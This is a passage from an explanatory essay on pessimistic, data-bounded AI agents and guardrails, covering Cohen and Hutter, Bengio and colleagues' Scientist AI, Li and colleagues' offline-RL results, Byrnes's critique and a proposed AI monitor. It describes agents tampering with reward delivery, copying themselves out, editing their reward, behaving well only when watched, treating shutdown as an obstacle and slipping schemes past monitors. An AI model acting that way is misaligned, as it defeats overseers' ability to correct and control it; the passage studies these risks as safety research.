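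Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail keeps only the more probable ones, using the same selection rule as the pessimistic imitator. A smaller α again keeps more theories. As long as the true theory is kept, the highest estimate among the kept theories is at least the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. The designers don't have to write down a safety rule, but they need data that contain information about harm, which Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't require.

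Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulation where an agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which of an action's ten features earned reward, so there were 1,024 possible theories. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicted with safety.

With 1,024 equally likely theories, an assurance of 95 per cent requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail seldom intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' estimates. Planning for the worst case had no clear advantage, even though the true theory was certain to be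 among the 1,024, few enough to consider one by one.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the open problems, because some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions no matter how much data there is. Another open problem is that a practical guardrail would be a learned estimator, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to find the estimator's errors.

### When an agent can alter the evidence

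An agent could also earn reward by tampering with how people deliver it. Cohen and Hutter consider an agent with two world-models that explain its rewards equally well. In one, the reward is whatever number someone types at a certain keyboard. In the other, it is how satisfied the operators are.

Suppose honest work scores 0.70 under both models, while seizing the keyboard scores 1.00 under the first and 0.10 under the second. An ordinary Bayesian agent that gives the models equal weight has a reason to try seizing the keyboard. If the first model is right, it gets 1.00 from then on. If the second is right, it can return to honest work and get 0.70, assuming people let it. The average is 0.85, minus whatever the agent loses by experimenting. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models compares worst cases, which are 0.10 for seizing the keyboard and 0.70 for honest work, so it continues to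 work honestly.

Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and do not claim to have settled the matter. In the spirit of pessimism, they take the worry more seriously than their own reassurance. The argument could fail if satisfaction takes many more bits to describe than a keyboard, because the second model might then have too little weight to stay in the set.

Bengio and colleagues analyse a similar problem for their guardrail. While harm is recorded properly, no amount of data can separate a theory that predicts harm from one that predicts records of harm, because their predictions are identical. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both theories. It can then block the first attempt to tamper with the records if the first theory counts tampering as harm. If an attempt succeeds, the altered records become evidence for the second theory, and the warning may disappear.

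### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Tampering is a danger because the agent is pursuing a particular result. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes avoiding this danger by building Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It could help human researchers and act as a guardrail for other companies' agents.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the design's central component, a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true, given its training data. Most text enters the data as a record of who claimed what, so a supplier's claim is recorded as "a supplier wrote that additive Z is safe", not as "additive Z is safe". Training rewards the predictor for explaining the data and never for what happens after somebody uses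 its answers.

They prove that, under stated assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous despite its guardrail. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are rare among all possible predictors, and that nothing in the training steers towards them.

The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains, and blocks the action if the logarithm of their ratio exceeds a threshold. If the chance of harm is one in a thousand with the action and one in a million without it, that logarithm is about 6.9. These probabilities are averages over theories. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.001 predicts certain disaster from mixing X and Y, and all the others predict none. That theory alone would stop Cohen and Hutter's agent from mixing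 them if β were above 0.999. The Scientist AI guardrail would put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand, and whether it blocked the action would depend on its threshold.

The theorem is about hidden goals in the predictor, not dangers that nobody has listed. Bengio and colleagues measure safety against what an ideal reasoner would believe given the data, and they exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data. If X and Y do react but the data and the prior both suggest that they don't, an honest predictor will report a low risk and the cell will be ruined.

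As of July 2026, the proposal was still far from a working guardrail for general agents. Bengio and colleagues state requirements for the step that converts raw text into records of claims, but do not give a complete algorithm for it. LawZero, the non-profit behind the project, describes the work in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions. It proposes experiments to test those assumptions and says it is still researching how to extend the predictor to systems that act.

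## Can a conservative agent do anything new?

A safeguard that stops an agent from doing anything unprecedented also stops it from making discoveries. Readers debated this conflict in the comments on Alex Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), which claims that some well-known arguments for catastrophic AI risk rest on misunderstandings of reinforcement learning.

One commenter wrote that offline learning, which uses a fixed record of data, is surprisingly stable and tolerates badly specified rewards. In this commenter's view, most notorious failures, such as the boat-racing agent that went round in circles collecting points, came from online learning. Another commenter, tailcalled, replied that an offline agent behaves well because its data contain no attempts at new things, so it doesn't learn to treat them as opportunities. But people want powerful AI for its new capabilities,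 so developers will probably get those capabilities some other way.

The reply to tailcalled conceded much of this but cited agents that learned to hop continuously even though many of their demonstrations showed falls. Tailcalled accepted that as slight generalisation beyond the data, and expected future AI to bring a flood of independently developed capabilities, at least on the scale of the industrial revolution.

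### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

The hopping agents come from Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Li and colleagues kept the recorded movements but replaced the rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the negatives of the true rewards, so that the agent lost points for hopping well.

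The agents often hopped much better than the policy that produced the record, and better than a policy trained to copy it. Some even beat agents trained on the true reward. According to the project page, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, the team trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on 30 datasets and saw the effect to varying degrees on most of the datasets.

Each recording ends when the hopper is about to fall, so the data don't cover what happens next. A pessimistic agent assumes the worst about anything outside its data, including falling, so it stays upright. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct, though the agent has no wish to stay alive.

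Suppose the reversed reward is −0.8 for every step of good hopping. With a discount factor of 0.99, hopping forever is worth −80. If the agent falls immediately, it enters situations that the record doesn't cover, where it assumes a reward of −1 at every step, for a total of −100. So it keeps hopping, even though the reward for each hop is negative. If the record had continued after the fall and shown a reward of 0 for lying on the ground, the same agent would have fallen deliberately.

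A detail of the experiment supports this reading. Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the end-of-episode markers from the data for the hopper and a two-legged walker. Normally no further reward follows such a marker, so falling would be attractive to an agent that loses points for hopping.

They found the same effect with Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration in a small grid, where touching a key earns 1 and touching lava loses 1. Recorded episodes that touched lava ended early, while an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. The algorithm found the key under all three wrong rewards, but a policy that imitated the recorded episodes did not find it.

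### What the data must already exclude

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately solves the following problem, even if its designers never wrote down a constraint:

maximise V_r̃(π), subject to π never leaving the support

Here r̃ is the recorded reward, which may be wrong, and V_r̃(π) is the value of policy π under it. Whether the solution is any good depends on which policies can stay within the support. Let r be the true reward and π* the best policy under it. The data have what Li and colleagues call a positive bias if

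V_r(π*) − V_r(π) ≤ ε

for some small ε, whenever π solves the constrained problem for any reward r̃ in a given class. The data must also cover π*. The agent's true loss is then at most about ε, plus an error that shrinks with more data and more pessimism. The same conditions limit its chance of ever leaving the support.

The experiments show how much this depends on the record. The half-cheetah in the table is a simulated running robot.

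| Record | Pattern in the data | Result with wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, policy of medium skill | Episodes stop before a fall, so longer ones score higher | Generally good with the two provably pessimistic algorithms |
| Walker and half-cheetah, expert policy | Staying within the data means acting like the expert | Expert-level with all five algorithms |
| Hopper and walker, many policies mixed | There are many ways to stay within the data | Generally worse than with the true reward |
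| Half-cheetah, non-expert policies | Every episode lasts 1,000 steps | In most cases, no better than the recorded behaviour |

In one half-cheetah dataset, the episodes scored from 0 to nearly 100, and none ended early. The agent could stay within the data whether it ran well or badly, and it performed worse as the rewards became more misleading.

One reader of the thread doubted the results for the decision transformer, one of the five algorithms, which performed about equally well under almost any reward. The reader thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that better design choices would have made it sensitive to reward. That would weaken one line of evidence, but not the results for the provably pessimistic algorithms, which are supported by a theorem.

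Li and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much of an agent's success comes from its data. They train the agent on each of the three wrong rewards and take the worst true score. They then divide the best achievable score by the difference between the best achievable score and that worst score. If the best achievable score is 100 and the worst of the three is 90, the measure is 10. If the worst is 50, it is 2. A developer who attributes an agent's good behaviour to its objective could run the same test, and might find that a meaningless objective produces the same behaviour.

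In the most useful experiment on safety, Li and colleagues took records that included unsafe steps, deleted every step that had incurred a safety cost, and trained ordinary offline agents on the rest. These agents did about as well as the best specialised safety algorithm for each task, although the specialised algorithms used all the data. The agents generally incurred low safety costs, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle. Li and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

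In each of these cases, somebody had already separated good behaviour from bad. The people who stopped the hopper's recordings before each fall supplied information that the wrong rewards lacked. A general model's data have seldom been filtered this way. The scientific literature includes careful experiments, careless ones and undetected frauds, all of which were published. An agent can stay within that record by working carefully or by cheating, so its behaviour depends on its reward.

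The result therefore doesn't show that pessimism corrects wrong objectives in general. Li and colleagues say so, and warn that the bias in a dataset can also work against what the user wants, in which case even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour. They also find that diverse data make an agent more sensitive to a wrong reward, which is a particular problem for general AI because its breadth comes from diverse data.

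### New wholes from familiar steps

The hopper shows that a conservative agent can produce something new. Its long run may appear nowhere in the record, but each hop ends in a position much like one where a recorded hop began. By choosing hops that end in such positions, the agent can keep hopping for longer than any recorded episode.

Li and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm on 15 tasks, such as pushing an object or opening a drawer. Each task had 110 recorded attempts, 10 made by a script and 100 by the same script with random disturbances. The agents then faced the same tasks with 50 goals that were not in the data. Even with wrong rewards, the two provably pessimistic algorithms generally did at least as well as imitation.

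Recombination can go much further in a laboratory. With 50 standard procedures, there are about 10^34 possible sequences of 20, and hardly any have been tried. Suppose one project turned raw powder into coated electrodes but failed to assemble a cell, while another bought coated electrodes and built good cells, and nobody has gone from powder to a working cell. If the agent's lower bounds on the chance of success are 90 per cent for the first stage and 80 per cent for the second, the whole process has at least a 72 per cent chance of success, provided that the agent's own electrodes are as good as the bought ones.

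That proviso is the problem of handoffs from long plans. Even with better handoffs, recombination has a limit, because familiar actions can have unfamiliar results. Weighing, mixing and heating are all routine, but a new electrolyte may behave in a way that nobody has seen. A support constraint on procedures would allow the experiment and any discovery that came from it, but would give little protection from a harmful one. An agent that is pessimistic about outcomes would have that protection, but it would rate the experiment poorly because nothing in its data shows what the mixture does, so it might never run it.

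### Patterns that people missed

A conservative agent can also improve on people by finding patterns in their records that they have missed. Suppose technicians let half of their cells rest overnight before charging them, for no particular reason. Of 1,000 rested cells, 62 per cent pass a durability test, against 50 per cent of 1,000 cells charged immediately, but nobody has compared the two groups. With 99 per cent confidence, the pass rate for rested cells is at least 58 per cent, which is better than the 56 per cent for the record as a whole. A pessimistic agent would therefore rest every cell. If the technicians had happened to rest the better cells, however, the agent would overestimate the benefit of resting.

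Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent that is 99 per cent pessimistic would find and exploit many patterns of this kind. This is plausible, because people overlook a lot in large records, but their theorem guarantees only that the agent will eventually do at least as well as its mentor.

But 99 per cent pessimism is far too low for the safety guarantee. To avoid the 20-bit danger in the earlier example, the agent could ignore at most five billionths of its belief. At 99 per cent it ignores up to two million times as much, so the bound gives no protection.

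Raising the agent's pessimism to the required level interferes surprisingly little with its use of statistical patterns. The lower bound for rested cells moves from 2.3 standard errors below the average to about 5.7, and six times as much data makes up the difference. But the agent has trouble following the pattern consistently, because no one has ever rested every cell for thirty nights in a row. It has to consider a world-model in which the thirtieth night brings disaster, so it would leave that night to the mentor, who might charge the cells at once as usual.

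The case for high performance is thus strongest at a level of pessimism where the case for safety is weakest. Later work does not solve this problem, since Cohen, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that they have no roadmap to the highest performance.

### Plans outside the data

Recombination and overlooked patterns might be enough for a good assistant, but Steven Byrnes (2025) considers agents that are meant to do more. His *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* replies to David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, who predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. They suggest controlling such agents by combining measurements of the world into a reward and adjusting it according to users' feedback. Byrnes agrees with the prediction but disagrees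 with this suggestion.

His objection is that such an agent may badly mispredict the reward for an inventive plan. It can't know a plan's reward before carrying it out, so it chooses between plans using a learned value function that predicts the reward. Training makes these predictions accurate for the kinds of plan the agent has tried, but an inventive plan is unlike those. After the agent carries out the plan, the actual reward corrects the value function for next time. For some plans the correction comes too late, and Byrnes gives the examples of an agent that copies itself to an outside computer or edits its own reward function.

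Developers now deal with bad behaviour by watching an agent, switching it off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. Byrnes calls this a great approach for today and expects it to work for a while. He argues that it will eventually fail, because an agent that plans well enough will treat being switched off as an obstacle to plan around. It might behave well while its developers are watching, so that they see nothing to correct.

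Byrnes criticizes an agent without data-support conservatism. A pessimistic agent would score the inventive plan low because its value is so uncertain, and would probably never copy itself anywhere. His argument shows the risk of relaxing that caution to get inventive plans, since the agent then acts on untested predictions and some of those actions can't be undone.

Byrnes also explains why today's language models may give a misleading impression of safety. Their first stage of training turns predictions of human text directly into behaviour, so they tend to act as people do. An agent that learns from the consequences of its own actions does not get this tendency from its training. He thinks language models still owe most of their abilities to imitation, but that reinforcement learning contributes a growing share, along with more callous behaviour.

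The same shift can weaken a constraint even if the rule itself stays the same. Suppose a record starts with a million human decisions and the agent adds 10,000 of its own each day. After 100 days, half the decisions in the record are the agent's, and after 1,000 days about 91 per cent are. A rule that keeps the agent close to its data then mostly keeps it close to its own past behaviour.

Something similar happens to a KL penalty if developers keep replacing the base policy with the latest version of the agent, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues propose for preserving coverage. Suppose each round of training allows a divergence of 1 nat. An action that the original policy took once in a billion times can reach about 6 per cent in the first round and 58 per cent in the second, and become certain in the third. An outsider therefore learns little from the fact that a developer uses a KL penalty,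 unless the developer also discloses the penalty's strength, its base policy, and how often that policy changes.

Developers have a reason to loosen the penalty, because it can hold back useful learning along with exploits, as it did in the experiment with default personas.

Some commenters on Turner's essay hoped to put off the problem by relying on imitation with light reinforcement learning, which steers a model without teaching it anything qualitatively new. They argued that this might bring AI close to human ability in safety research, and that developers could then use those systems to work out how to train riskier ones. One guessed very tentatively that reinforcement learning on code had improved the models of early 2024 as much as a two- to threefold increase in computing power would have. Another pointed out that AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, needed a massive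 amount of reinforcement learning to come near the best human players.

This plan requires much less of a conservative agent, since it only has to do what skilled researchers do, perhaps faster and in greater quantity. Its success depends on how much of safety research is work that people already know how to do. If the research needs an idea that nobody has had, an agent that imitates today's researchers, only faster, may not find it in time.

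### Growing the support

The main reply to Byrnes is that the support doesn't have to stay fixed. People can add to it by running supervised trials, answering the agent's questions and collecting new data. The agent is always cautious, but it can do more things with confidence as the support grows.

The three-option example shows how small the loss from this can be. The agent prefers A, whose lower bound is 0.65, to C, which is estimated at 0.95 ± 0.60 after one trial. If an overseer orders four more trials of C and the average stays at 0.95, the interval narrows to about ± 0.27 and the lower bound rises to 0.68, so the agent switches to C. If C had really been worth only 0.35, the four trials would have lost about 1.4 in total compared with using A. If it is worth 0.95, every later use gains 0.25 over A.

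Laboratories and software companies already introduce new things this way, and it works well where a failed trial does little damage and is easy to recognize. For example, developers can run a program against a set of tests in isolation, and engineers can put a battery cell through its charging cycles in a fireproof box. Here tailcalled's objection is much weaker, because the new capabilities come from the trials and the agent can stay conservative between them.

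Trials can't establish the safety of an action whose failure is irreversible. Ruling out a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 trials, and if the chance is that high, the trials themselves have a 95 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

Engineers often avoid this by testing on a small scale, but then the new data extends the support only at that scale. A battery ten times as large in every dimension has a thousand times the volume but only a hundred times the surface, so each part of the surface has to shed ten times as much heat. A mixture that was harmless in the small cell may catch fire in the large one. Engineers understand heat well enough that a good theory can predict what will happen at the larger scale. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting whether an agent that behaves well with limited access will still behave well with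 more. If the agent can tell a trial from deployment, as Byrnes fears, trials provide little evidence about what it will do later.

Supervision also assumes that somebody can judge the results. In the discussion of Turner's essay, one commenter suggested training a second copy of the original model to imitate human judgements of which actions are egregiously bad. This monitor would check everything the agent does, and people would review the most suspicious 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 actions a day for an agent that takes a million.

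The commenter defended this arrangement by arguing that the monitor would be as competent as the agent, as long as reinforcement learning had taught the agent nothing new. Another commenter objected that a harmful scheme can be easier to produce than to detect, especially if it consists of many steps that each look innocent. Growing the support weakens the arrangement further, because the trials are meant to teach the agent something new. Developers can retrain the monitor on the results of the trials, but only if people who understand those results label them.

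A supervised trial can make the agent less safe when people can't judge the result. If reviewers keep approving an unfamiliar kind of theoretical argument because it reads well, the agent loses the uncertainty that had kept it cautious, as it did with the polished proposals that a reviewer overrated.

A larger support also weakens the protection that Li and colleagues found. The hopper stayed upright under a reversed reward because its data contained no other way to continue. Every successful trial adds another way to continue, so the agent's behavior depends more on the reward. As the agent's range of abilities grows, it needs a more accurate objective, and trials can provide one only for results that somebody can check.

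Developers could add a result to the record only after an independent test confirms it, for example by showing that a battery cell still holds its charge after 1,000 cycles. This would keep out most of the reviewers' mistakes. But the support would grow fastest where results are quick and easy to measure, while the agent would remain overly cautious, or keep asking for help, in work whose value takes years to appear.
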